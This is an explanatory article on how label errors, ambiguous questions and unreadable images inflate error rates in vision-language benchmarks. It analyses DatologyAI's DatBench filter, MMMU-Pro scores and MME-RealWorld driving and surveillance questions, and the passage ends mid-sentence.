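# Label errors and unreadable images in vision-language benchmarks: how much is noise and how it is filtered out

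## What makes a benchmark question noise

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions, each with an image and an answer key (the answer counted as correct). A scoring rule compares the model's answer with the key. It usually checks the option letter for multiple-choice questions, while for short written answers it may require an exact match or have a second model compare the two. Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) used a second model for *JAMMEval*, a revised collection of Japanese benchmarks. They gave GPT-5.1 the question, the key and the answer, but not the image, and had it mark the answer correct or incorrect. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right under the scoring rule, and developers report this number when they release a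 model.

A person or a program wrote every answer key, sometimes hastily, and some keys are wrong, even though many researchers call them the "ground truth". Other questions have several good answers, and some images are too poor for anyone to read. Such questions add noise to accuracy scores, and several research groups have tried to count and remove them.

### Three kinds of fault

A street photograph might show three bicycles leaning on a railing, a café table with a cup and a newspaper on it, and a door in the background with a house number.

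A label error is an answer key that is wrong for the image. For example, the key for "How many bicycles lean on the railing?" might be 2 when the image shows a different number. Scoring against that key penalizes models that count correctly and rewards any that make the same mistake as the annotator.

An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer, but the answer key accepts only some of them. If the key for "What is on the table?" is "cup", then "newspaper" counts as a mistake even when the image shows both. Sugiura and colleagues also class questions about matters of taste as ambiguous, since the answers vary from person to person.

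An image is unreadable if a careful person cannot make out what the question asks about. For example, the answer key for "What is the house number?" is 47, but someone has shrunk the photograph so much that the number is a grey smudge. The key may still be correct, because whoever wrote it saw the full-size picture. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) examines 39,181 photographs taken by blind people and separates content that nobody can recognise from content that lies outside the frame. In both cases the honest answer is "I can't tell", but a benchmark whose key is a number gives no credit for it.

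Noise is the share of questions with at least one of these faults. The categories partly overlap, since a blurred sign can be read two ways. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenes from different countries, reports such questions, in which the visible evidence did not single out one option.

Some scoring errors come from the grader rather than the question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats grading issues as a separate category and gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". A better scoring rule fixes this without changing the answer key.

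Blind-solvable questions are also distinct from faulty ones. Models can answer them correctly without seeing the image, as with "How many wheels does the bicycle have?" *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI team, 2026), from the data-curation company that built the cleaned benchmark suite DatBench, gives real examples: the number of stages in a mosquito's development, or the colour of a toilet. The answer key is right and the picture is clear, but the question tests general knowledge instead of sight. Such questions therefore raise scores, whereas faulty ones mostly lower them.

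A valid but hard question can produce the same scores as a mislabeled one. Suppose an image shows three bicycles in plain view and a fourth behind a parked van, with only its handlebar showing. The key is 4, but every model answers 3 and is marked wrong. If there were no fourth bicycle and the key were mistakenly 2, the models would also answer 3 and be marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) begins its study of image benchmarks with this problem, since one would expect repeated failure equally from a hard image and a wrong label.

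### Where the faults come from

Annotators are the oldest source of noise. In ImageNet, the best-studied case, photographs are sorted into 1,000 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, blame its missing and overlapping labels largely on minimally trained crowd workers. The task design also caused errors. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the original annotators only had to confirm or reject one proposed label per image, which Volkov and colleagues say typically came from the search query that had retrieved the picture. Annotators could therefore accept a plausible label without seeing a better one.

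Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a tidy way of thinking about this. They write an annotator's error as a sum of three terms:

error = difficulty of the item + lasting traits of the annotator + passing circumstances

Poor resolution and clutter belong to the first term, lack of expertise to the second, and fatigue and distraction to the third. The split matters for repairs because taking the majority answer from more people averages out tiredness and some individual quirks, but does little about an image that misleads everybody in the same direction. Chew and colleagues tested the model on a text task, so applying it to image questions is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

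Because annotation costs money, benchmark builders also reuse labels made for other purposes, along with any errors in them. POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph, takes its answers from the labels in COCO, an older collection of photographs. If the COCO annotators overlooked an object, POPE wrongly lists "no" as the correct answer. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled POPE's images to check for such errors. Volkov and colleagues found the same problem in test sets derived from ImageNet.

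More recently, models have begun to write answer keys. The pipeline that generated *GeoDrive-Bench* attached wrong option letters to some questions, most often those about colours, signs and traffic signals. *VISTAQA* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro miscounting cushions, dice pips and items of food while drafting benchmark questions, but no error rate. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate for training data. A large open model rewrote answers to questions about images, and about 40% of the counting answers contained a wrong number, which human annotators corrected by hand. Without such correction, a benchmark will have wrong keys and may also favour models related to the one that wrote them, since they may repeat its miscounts and be marked correct.

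The image itself can also be faulty. *VisualOverload* (2025) criticizes many older question sets for relying on low-resolution images. Baiamonte and colleagues inspected computer-drawn charts and tables and judged only about 88% of the images acceptable. The rest had problems such as cropped content, faint labels or tiny type. Low resolution can also make people disagree about what an image shows, which is one reason *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) used CIFAR-10 as a dataset on which humans would disagree.

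The share of unreadable images depends heavily on who took the photos. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers why people had given different answers to each of about 45,000 questions. Workers cited a low-quality image for 23.8% of the questions that blind people had asked with their phones, and for 2.6% of those from VQA v2, a standard research benchmark.

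### What noise does to a score

A short formula captures most of the effect. Let n be the share of faulty questions, a the share of valid questions that a model answers correctly, and q the probability that its answer matches the key of a faulty question. The reported score s is then

s = (1 − n)a + nq

The share of faulty questions that a perfect model gets marked right, q, depends on the mix of faults. Suppose 5% of all questions have wrong keys, 3% are ambiguous with two equally good answers, and 2% are four-option questions about unreadable images. A perfect model never matches a wrong key, picks the accepted answer to half the ambiguous questions, and guesses a quarter of the unreadable ones correctly. It earns 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 of the 10 percentage points these questions are worth. With a faulty share of n = 0.10 and q = 2/10 = 0.20, the perfect model scores 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, or 92%.

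A model with a = 0.98 scores 0.882 + 0.02 = 90.2%. Its recorded errors come to 9.8% of all questions. Of these, 8 points are faulty questions whose key it failed to match, and 1.8 points are real mistakes. About 82% of its recorded errors are therefore the fault of the benchmark. With n and q held fixed, that share climbs steeply as models get better:

| Correct on valid questions (a) | Reported score (s) | Share of recorded errors due to faulty questions |
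|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.0% | 18% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 31% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 47% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 64% |
| 98% | 90.2% | 82% |
| 100% | 92.0% | 100% |

If 10% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, they cause a small share of a weak model's errors but most of a strong model's. They also make a single score hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets 20% of the faulty questions right (q). A reported score of 90.2% then means its accuracy on valid questions (a) is 98% if 10% of the questions are faulty, but only about 94% if 5% are. The error rate on valid questions is about three times as high in the second case, and nobody can tell which case applies without knowing the share of faulty questions (n).

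Wrong labels and ambiguous questions can account for most of a model's apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on speeding up image-reading agents, examines 234 POPE answers that its system gave after a single view and that the original keys marked wrong. Under corrected keys, 137 of them were right. Another 41 were answers to questions that the relabelling had dropped as ambiguous, leaving 56 genuine mistakes, about a quarter of the total. The system had sent other questions on for further checking, so the proportion across all its answers may well differ.

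In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks on which models already scored close to the top, fourteen of them text or tables and one visual. On most of these benchmarks, label noise explained more than half of the models' failures, but real failures on simple tasks remained. Developers tend to retire a benchmark once they attribute the remaining errors to noise, so the real failures go unexamined.

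The formula also shows how noise affects comparisons between models. If two models have the same q, noise shrinks the gap between their scores, so a one-point lead on the valid questions becomes a 0.9-point lead in the overall score. If q differs, noise can erase that lead, because a weaker model that matches nine more faulty keys in every hundred also gains 0.9 points.

Concern about label errors predates VLMs. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used image, text and audio test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Removing the errors barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first under the original labels ranked 29th under the corrected ones, so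 it had reproduced the annotators' mistakes unusually often.

### How people find faulty questions

The most direct method is relabelling, in which people, sometimes with help from models, redo the answer key. The *GeoDrive-Bench* reviewers saw the driving scene, the relevant traffic rule and the proposed answer, and marked each question valid, invalid or ambiguous. Showing reviewers a proposed answer saves time but may sway them. Volkov and colleagues showed model predictions to their annotators and list this risk among the limitations of their work.

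Relabelling a large benchmark is slow, so most projects first select a subset of questions to check. A failure screen is a rule that selects the questions which a set of models all get wrong. Guo calls the selected images survivors. Some builders keep them as a new, harder benchmark, while others treat them as possibly faulty. The screen misses a faulty question if even one model matches the key by luck. If 27 models guessed independently on a four-option question about an unreadable image, the chance that all of them missed would be 0.75 to the 27th power, about 0.04%. Real models share habits and do not guess independently, but screens should still catch wrong keys far more readily than ambiguity or blur, at least where answers are easy to guess by chance. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, which takes more human time and still misses any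 question where all the models agree with a wrong key.

The step after the screen uses either a person or a judge model, a model that checks an answer key or grades another model's answer. DatologyAI used GPT-5.2 as the judge and showed it both the question and its answer key.

Any such method can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged questions that are truly faulty, and its recall, the share of faulty questions that get flagged. In the ImageNet part of the 2021 audit, an algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and crowd workers confirmed 2,916 of them as errors, a precision of 54%. Experts who spent 67 seconds on an image, compared with the crowd's 5, found almost the same error rate in a sample of the flagged images, so the precision figure seems reliable. Recall was much lower. The experts also checked images the algorithm had not flagged and found 16% of them faulty, which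 led Northcutt and colleagues to put the true error rate nearer 20% than 6%. On that estimate, the algorithm caught roughly three in ten faulty images. However, more than half of those it missed showed both the labelled object and another candidate, so they were closer to ambiguous than mislabelled.

The discard rate, the share of questions that a filter removes, follows from these quantities:

discard rate = noise × recall ÷ precision

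Deleting every flagged ImageNet image would have given a discard rate of 11%, compared with a noise rate of about 20%, and nearly half of the deleted images would have been fine. A filter with high recall and low precision has a discard rate above the noise rate. DatologyAI's filter removed 42% of the questions in its spatial-reasoning category, but estimating the noise from that figure requires knowing the filter's precision and recall.

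## DatBench: how 33 datasets were filtered and what was thrown out

The 42% figure comes from DatBench, a benchmark suite that DatologyAI released in January 2026 and described in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*. The company pooled about 470,000 questions, all from 33 public datasets, and sorted them into nine categories such as charts, documents, counting and spatial reasoning. It then rewrote multiple-choice questions, removed questions that models could answer without the image, removed faulty questions, and selected those that best separate strong models from weak ones. This was partly to reduce the computation needed for testing, which developers repeat many times while building a model. DatologyAI reports that the final selection runs 13 times faster on average than the full pool.

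The filtering depends on the answers of 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by the standards of January 2026. Twenty-one of them belong to the Qwen and InternVL families and probably share some weaknesses. DatologyAI also capped each answer at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), so a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before finishing a hard problem. If all 27 models fail a question, that is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong answer key than if 27 unrelated models of the highest ability had failed it.

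### Rewriting multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions reward guessing and supply a list of possible answers, which models don't get in ordinary use. DatologyAI removed the options wherever it could and asked for a written answer. Qwen3-30B, a text model, then checked whether that answer meant the same as the answer key.

On AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, the 27 models averaged 77.56% with answer options and 40.53% without them. Guessing explains only a small part of this drop. If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 77.56% corresponds to k of about 70%, which is still roughly 30 points above the score without options. The explanation DatologyAI stresses is that options help a model rule out wrong answers. But a question written for four options can also become vague without them, and then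 a sensible answer may not match the answer key.

DatologyAI saw this second problem in MMBench and MME-RealWorld and kept their answer options. It did the same for LogicVista, where the task is to pick the next picture in a sequence.

DatBench used circular evaluation for questions that had to stay multiple-choice. Suppose the options for "Which animal is in the picture?" are cat, dog, horse and cow. The tester asks the question four times, moving every option along one place each time, so that the right answer appears once under each letter. The model earns the point only if it picks the right animal all four times. Random guessing succeeds with probability (1/4)⁴, about 0.4%, and a model that always answers "A" never succeeds. Weak models that had scored 20 to 30% under ordinary scoring fell to nearly zero. The rule also lowers the scores of inconsistent models. A model that gets each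 rotation right with an independent probability of 90% passes only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the questions.

### Removing questions that need no image

Next, all 27 models answered the questions from the text alone. DatologyAI set a threshold for each dataset and removed the questions that too many models got right. For most open-ended questions, one correct answer was enough to remove the question. Multiple-choice and counting questions are easier to guess, so their thresholds were higher: 4 models for the counting set CountBench, 5 for AI2D, 6 for MMBench and 8 for RealWorldQA, a set of everyday photographs.

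This step removed 254,146 of 471,120 questions, or 54%, far more than the search for faulty questions did. The "general" category, which consists almost entirely of VQA v2, lost 72% of its questions, while the other eight categories together lost 38%.

DatologyAI concludes that models can answer over 70% of VQA v2 from language alone, but this figure counts every question that at least one of 27 models got right, so no single model necessarily reached it. If each model had an independent 4.6% chance of guessing an answer, at least one would be right on 72% of the questions (1 − 0.954²⁷). Real models tend to give similar answers and surely do better than 4.6%, so this is not an estimate of their ability. But many VQA v2 questions ask only for a yes or a no, and one model that disagrees with the majority can be enough to get such a question removed.

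The higher thresholds raise a similar concern. For four-option questions, DatologyAI set the threshold at 6 by rounding down 27/4 = 6.75, the average number of models that would guess right. If the models guessed independently under ordinary scoring, more than six would be right on about 53% of questions, so the filter would discard about half of a dataset even if every question required the image. Circular scoring would make this many lucky guesses rare, but the paper does not specify how DatologyAI scored the text-only runs.

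The gap between a model's accuracy with and without the image is a better guide to how much a category depends on vision. DatologyAI measured an average gap of 60.2 percentage points for counting and 13.0 for mathematics. Questions that a model can answer without the image are not noise, so the 54% is not an error rate.

### The quality filter

DatologyAI looked for faulty questions in two stages. The first was a failure screen with all 27 models. In the second, a judge model, GPT-5.2, received the image, the question and the answer key. It returned a one-sentence reason and three yes-or-no verdicts on whether the question was ambiguous, whether the key was wrong, and whether answering required a higher resolution. DatologyAI removed every question that received at least one "yes".

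In the prompt, which *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* prints in full, DatologyAI asks the judge to decide whether the key is strictly correct and unambiguous given the image. It lists four grounds for rejecting a key:

- the image is missing, corrupted or unreadable
- the question refers to details that are not in the image
- the key is factually wrong
- the question has several valid answers, but the key accepts only one phrasing

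If an answer key is doubtful, the judge should "prefer marking it as invalid". DatologyAI says it would rather discard a valid hard question than keep a bad one.

DatologyAI's prompt told the judge that no current state-of-the-art model had answered the question, although the models tested were small and did not include GPT-5.2. That claim, combined with the instruction to reject when in doubt, encourages the judge to reject an answer key that is merely hard for it to follow. The prompt also uses the same "wrong key" verdict for all four grounds for rejection, including unreadable images and ambiguity, so DatologyAI's count of "incorrect" questions doesn't show what share are true label errors.

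DatologyAI chose this method because earlier research had found that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. That is plausible for a question such as "What colour is the car?", where a model can check the answer key by looking at the picture. It is less obvious for a physics problem with a numerical answer, since checking the number may require solving the problem.

The paper shows a few of the judge's verdicts as examples, but DatologyAI doesn't report having people check a sample of the verdicts, so the filter's precision is unknown. Human reviewers did measure precision for the 2021 ImageNet audit.

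### Selecting questions that separate models

Many sound questions reveal little because nearly every model gets them right, or because success on them has little to do with general ability. The last step ranks questions by how well they separate strong models from weak ones. The measure is the point-biserial correlation, a standard statistic for comparing a right-or-wrong result with a continuous score:

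r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average overall score of the models that answered the question correctly, M₀ is the average for those that did not, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of models that were right.

If four models have overall scores of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the standard deviation of their scores is 11.2 points. If only the two best models answer a question correctly, then M₁ = 65, M₀ = 45 and p = 0.5, so r = 20/11.2 × 0.5 = 0.89. If only the two weakest answer it correctly, r = −0.89.

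DatologyAI kept the questions with the highest correlations. Among document questions, the best 40% provided about 90% of the total discriminating power, measured as the sum of all the correlations. The sum was highest with about three quarters of the questions, because many of the rest had negative correlations. DatologyAI attributes negative correlations to shortcuts in the text, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and test questions that leaked into training data. Wrong answer keys could also produce them, because strong models lose the point for answering correctly while a weaker model gains it by making the same mistake as the annotator. This step may therefore remove some label errors that the failure screen cannot catch because one model matched the key.

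With only 27 models, the ranking is imprecise. A question unrelated to ability would show a correlation above 0.38 or below −0.38 about one time in twenty. The top-scoring questions out of hundreds of thousands will include some that scored well by chance, so part of the measured advantage is likely to disappear on new models. DatologyAI chose this statistic over more elaborate methods from educational testing because those need results from hundreds of models. It also expects the best selection to change for larger models.

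This selection step would drop any question that every model fails, because such a question doesn't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Without these questions, a benchmark would leave little room for better models to show improvement, so DatologyAI reserved up to 20% of the places in DatBench for questions that all 27 models had failed and the judge had approved. A second version, DatBench-Full, skips the selection and keeps everything that passed the earlier filters.

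### How much the judge removed

The quality filter removed 13,981 of 460,325 questions, or 3.04%. Rates for individual datasets vary widely:

| Dataset | Questions | Flagged (all 27 models failed) | Removed by judge | Discard rate | Share of flagged questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university-level exam questions) | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% | 49% |
| ChartQAPro (complex charts) | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% | 48% |
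| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 3,040 | 512 | 220 | 7.2% | 43% |
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 100,424 | 6,068 | 5,531 | 5.5% | 91% |
| ChartQA (simpler charts) | 2,500 | 57 | 36 | 1.4% | 63% |
| VQA v2 (everyday photographs) | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7% | 69% |
| Whole pool | 460,325 | 19,048 | 13,981 | 3.04% | 73% |

The overall rate mostly reflects two large, old datasets, VQA v2 and OCR-VQA, which supply 68% of the questions. It excludes one dataset, OCRBench v2, but including it would raise the rate only to 3.09%. Of the 34 datasets and subsets that DatologyAI lists, half lost less than 2% of their questions, and DocVQA, a set of scanned documents, lost two out of 5,349. Filtering removed 42% of the spatial questions, nearly all of them about driving and surveillance scenes from MME-RealWorld.

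The judge removed 3.04% of the original pool. DatologyAI discarded more than half of that pool as blind-solvable, but few of the 13,981 questions are likely to be among those, because models rarely solve a question without its image if they all fail it with the image. The judge therefore removed between 6% and 7% of the questions that survived the blind test.

The high discard rates in the table for MMMU-Pro and ChartQAPro may be weaker evidence than DatologyAI suggests that expert-written datasets are much noisier than standard ones. A dataset's discard rate is the share of its questions that are flagged multiplied by the share of flagged questions that the judge rejects. For MMMU-Pro, that is 49.4% × 49.1% = 24.3%. For VQA v2, it is 1.1% × 69.0% = 0.7%. The judge rejected a smaller share of the flagged questions in MMMU-Pro than in VQA v2, so the whole difference in discard rates comes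 from the share flagged. Small models would probably fail far more exam questions than questions about everyday photographs, even if every answer key were right.

An imperfect judge makes this worse, because hard benchmarks will look noisy even if they aren't. If the judge wrongly rejects 30% of the sound questions it sees, a benchmark with a perfect answer key would lose 15% of its questions when the small models fail half of them, but only 0.3% when they fail 1%.

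Low rates can also be misleading. Only 8 of LogicVista's 448 puzzles defeated all 27 models, and the judge removed 2 of them. Lucky guesses may explain the low count, because LogicVista kept its multiple-choice format and the screen skips any question where at least one model matches the key.

### Testing the MMMU-Pro rate against top scores

MMMU-Pro can be used to check the judge without human reviewers. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues adapted an earlier exam collection, MMMU, by dropping questions that text-only models could answer, adding more answer options, and making a version in which the question appears inside the image. Developers do not all use the same version. Google, for example, has reported an average of the ten-option and image-only versions.

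If all 420 questions the judge removed were unusable, and a model could match their keys only by chance, a perfect model would score about 78% on ten-option questions. In the formula s = (1 − n)a + nq, a is 1, n is 0.243 and q is 0.10, which gives 0.757 + 0.024. With four options, q is 0.25 and the maximum score is about 82%.

Current models score well above both figures. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 4 omit MMMU-Pro, so the best recent results come from independent testers. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*, which uses the four-option version, reports 90.64% for Claude Fable 5.1 as of September 2026. Vals AI lists 37 models above 82% and no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

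The assumption must therefore be wrong. If a model can match an unusable key only by chance, a score of 90.64% on four-option questions means that at most 12.5% of MMMU-Pro, or about 216 questions, is unusable. That is about half the share that DatologyAI removed. Even if the judge had flagged all of them, its precision on this dataset would be at most 216/420, or 51%.

The same score shows that the failure screen alone can establish little about the answer keys. Claude Fable 5.1 missed about 160 questions. Assuming that Vals AI and DatologyAI used the same 1,730 questions, it matched the key on at least 690 of the 855 that all 27 small models had failed. Most of those failures therefore came from the small models' weakness or from stricter scoring, not from keys that no capable model would match.

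GPT-5.2's own score casts more doubt on the filter. Vals AI reports 86.67%, which means GPT-5.2 disagreed with the answer key on about 230 questions. Even if the judge had removed all of those, about 190 of the 420 removed questions would be ones that GPT-5.2 answered correctly according to the key but rejected when asked to check them. A few of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but chance cannot plausibly account for most of them.

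The 12.5% is not a firm upper limit on noise, though, because a model can match a faulty key other than by chance. If all 420 removed questions were faulty, a model that answered every other question correctly would need to match the key on 61% of the 420 to reach 90.64%. Some of those matches could come from ambiguous questions, where a model may see two defensible answers and still work out which one the examiner wanted, especially if only one is among the options. Others could come from memorization, since MMMU-Pro has been public for about two years and a model that saw the keys in training could reproduce the wrong ones. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations from the filter simply removing sound questions.

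The judge marked 331 of the 420 questions as ambiguous, but some of that ambiguity would be absent from the original exam if DatologyAI removed the answer options. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* does not make clear whether MMMU-Pro kept them. It leaves the dataset off its list of those that stayed multiple choice, but treats it as multiple choice in a passage on blind thresholds. The judge's prompt mentions an image, a question and a key, but no options.

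Over-removal seems the most likely main explanation, because the prompt favours rejection and the judge model could answer many of the rejected questions. Subject specialists could settle the matter fairly cheaply by reviewing 100 randomly chosen questions from the 420, which would give the precision to within about ten percentage points.

### Surplus data and lost expert questions

DatologyAI anticipates part of this criticism, acknowledging that a judge may mistake valid specialist reasoning for a fault and that the filter may remove some good hard questions. It argues that losing a sound question does little harm when there are hundreds of thousands to choose from, whereas keeping a bad one penalizes correct answers every time someone runs the benchmark.

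This works well for VQA v2, which would still have nearly 200,000 questions if the judge had removed ten times as many. It works less well for expert material, because the surplus is mostly where the judge removes least, and a question about a kitchen photograph cannot replace one about a circuit diagram or a tissue sample. MMMU-Pro contributes 1,730 questions to the pool, under 1% of its category.

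The filter also tends to remove correctly labeled questions that require reasoning beyond GPT-5.2. An unsolved question stays in only if GPT-5.2 can confirm its answer key, and the model is instructed to reject when in doubt. The hardest questions left in DatBench therefore reflect the limits of one model from late 2025, and a stronger model has fewer chances to show where it is better.

DatologyAI recommends DatBench for repeated testing during development and DatBench-Full for final reports. A team comparing several small models benefits from a quick, clean test, and removing the questions that all of them fail does not change their ranking. The filter is much less useful for measuring the best current models or finding out how many answer keys in MMMU-Pro are wrong, because it is based on the failures of small models.

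DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells data curation and argues in the paper that better evaluation is itself a curation problem. DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* then cites gains on DatBench as evidence that the company's method of curating training data works. A high estimate of noise in public benchmarks helps such a business, but nothing in the results suggests that DatologyAI tuned the filter to favour its products. It published the code, the judge's prompt and the counts for every dataset, which outsiders need in order to test the 24.3% figure.

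## MME-RealWorld: driving and surveillance images that may be too poor to read

Nearly all the spatial questions that DatologyAI removed came from *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests VLMs on images that people also find difficult, such as satellite images, financial tables, crowded street scenes and frames from traffic and security cameras. DatologyAI attributes the removals mainly to poor resolution, but its own counts fit that explanation fairly well for surveillance images and rather badly for driving images.

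### Small objects in large photographs

Zhang and colleagues picked 13,366 images by hand from more than 300,000 in public datasets and on the internet. A team of 25 annotators and 7 specialists then produced 29,429 questions. The average image has about 3 million pixels, or about 2,000 × 1,500, and the largest measures 5,304 × 7,952. Very large satellite images raise the average, so the driving and surveillance frames may well be smaller.

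The driving part uses 2,715 frames from car-mounted cameras. Its questions cover vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals, and some ask what a road user is about to do. The surveillance part, which Zhang and colleagues call "monitoring", has 1,601 images taken by day and night from drones, fixed cameras and infrared cameras. About 70% of its 2,694 questions ask for a count or a sum of counts.

The objects are deliberately small. No object in a question may cover more than a tenth of the image, and questions about driving scenes focus on objects that cover less than a hundredth. In a 2,000 × 1,500 image, a hundredth is a square about 173 pixels on each side, which is more than enough to read a road sign. But these are only upper limits, so a sign 30 pixels across, which covers 0.03% of the image, would also qualify.

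Each question has four written options and a fifth, E, for when none of them is right. E is correct for at most 5% of the questions, but nearly all the models that Zhang and colleagues checked for this chose it far more often. The researchers conclude that the models failed to find the object. E is also the closest option to "I can't make it out", but choosing it earns no credit if the annotators did find the object.

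The annotation rules were meant to keep unreadable images out. Annotators had to make sure that a person could always find the answer in the image, and at least two researchers cross-checked each question. However, according to the appendix of *MME-RealWorld*, a researcher wrote the driving answers from the labels of the source datasets, some of which include three-dimensional annotations and maps. An answer can therefore be correct even if the image doesn't show enough to determine it. This risk is greatest for the 614 questions about what a driver or pedestrian intends to do, because one frame may not reveal an intention that a recording of the drive would.

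Zhang and colleagues say that most questions are hard even for people and that several annotators had to answer and double-check them. One image contains 133 vehicles to count. Their main result tables list no human score, and the claim that people can always find the answer is based on the annotation rules, not on a test with people who hadn't seen the answer key.

### What the 42% consists of

The judge model, GPT-5.2, could give a question up to three verdicts, so the last three columns overlap:

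| Dataset | Questions | All 27 models failed | Removed by judge | Discard rate | Ambiguous | Wrong key | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% | 2,076 | 1,723 | 759 |
| MME-RealWorld, monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8% | 1,197 | 898 | 1,015 |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | 38 | 20 | 2.6% | 12 | 18 | 1 |
| All spatial questions | 8,462 | 4,153 | 3,560 | 42.07% | 3,285 | 2,639 | 1,775 |

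The 42.07% figure is the pooled rate for all spatial questions, although the introduction to *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* applies it only to the driving questions. The introduction attributes the losses to wrong labels and objects that are "unrecognizable even to a human observer", while a later passage attributes them mainly to insufficient resolution.

GPT-5.2 marked 92% of the removed questions as ambiguous, 74% as having a wrong answer key and 50% as having images too low in resolution. It marked the resolution as too low for 76% of the removed monitoring questions but only 35% of the removed driving questions.

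The low-resolution verdict also made little difference to the total. At most 268 questions were removed for low resolution alone, because the judge also flagged all the others as ambiguous or as having the wrong answer key. Without the resolution verdict, DatologyAI would still have discarded at least 3,292 questions, or 38.9%.

According to the judge's output, most of the driving questions it removed had some problem other than poor resolution. A separate field for resolution was "false" for 1,439 of the 2,198 removed questions. Without that field, the other verdicts could hide many cases of poor resolution, because a blurred sign can seem ambiguous and the prompt counted an unreadable image as a wrong key.

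The prompt lists grounds for calling a key invalid but gives no criterion for the "needs high resolution" field. The phrase could mean that the image is too coarse to answer the question, or that the question requires a close look at an image that is sharp enough. MME-RealWorld includes many questions of the second kind by design, so removing them would defeat its purpose.

Missing answer options may explain many of the ambiguity verdicts, as they may for MMMU-Pro. DatologyAI argues that an exact count is ambiguous in crowded scenes and that the options mainly test whether a model can tell tens from hundreds. The judge's prompt does not mention options, and if GPT-5.2 saw "How many vehicles are there?" with the key 133 and no alternatives, it had good reason to call the question ambiguous. The models had a much clearer task because they chose among five options. Rerunning the judge with the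 options clearly included would show how much this matters.

An older result suggests that many of the removed monitoring questions were usable. In the 2024 tests by Zhang and colleagues, InternVL-2 answered 51% of the monitoring questions correctly on a single pass. It appears to be the model that DatologyAI lists as InternVL2-8B. Suppose the 49.8% of questions that the judge removed were all unusable, so that a model could match their keys only by chance, one time in five. By the formula s = (1 − n)a + nq, InternVL-2 must then have answered 83% of the remaining questions correctly:

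a = (0.514 − 0.498 × 0.2) / 0.502 = 0.83

That is hard to believe for a small model from 2024 on questions that mostly involve counting people and cars, especially as InternVL2-8B passed only 14.6% of all spatial questions under DatologyAI's stricter scoring. More probably, the model could match many of the removed answer keys more often than chance, perhaps by using the options to pick the right order of magnitude. For driving, the same calculation gives a believable 45%, so it isn't evidence for or against the judge there.

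*SAFIRE* (2026), another safety-related benchmark, tests models on images of fire and smoke. Human reviewers found annotation errors in 12.9% of a sample of 2,800 multiple-choice questions, and most of the errors were correctable. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 percentage points higher on the corrected sample than on the full benchmark, though the two sets do not contain the same questions. The 12.9% is not an estimate for MME-RealWorld, because fire scenes differ from traffic scenes, but it shows that a human count can be much lower than a figure like 42%.

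### Why so many questions reached the judge

All 27 models failed the same 51% of the driving questions and 58% of the monitoring questions, which would be very surprising under ordinary multiple-choice scoring. If 27 models guess independently among five options, the chance that all of them miss a question is 0.8²⁷, or 0.24%. If the models had guessed on every driving question, about 12 questions would have gone to the judge, but 2,560 did.

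The likely reason is circular evaluation. DatologyAI does not state how many times it asked each MME-RealWorld question, but its compute table implies five, one for each rotation of the options. The table lists 32,753 samples for diagrams and tables, a category with 5,933 questions from MME-RealWorld and 3,088 from AI2D, and 5,933 × 5 + 3,088 = 32,753. The count for scene text fits in the same way. The spatial count, 40,131, fits if the 764 RealWorldQA questions account for the 1,641 samples left over, which they could if some of them have fewer options to rotate.

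The scores also support this. Most of the 27 models scored below 20% on the original spatial questions, which is worse than the expected result of guessing once per question among five options.

Under five-rotation scoring, a guessing model passes with probability (1/5)⁵, or 0.032%, and all 27 fail 99% of the time. A question about an unreadable image is therefore almost certain to reach the judge. So are many sound but difficult ones. If a model answers each rotation correctly with independent probability p, it passes the question with probability p⁵:

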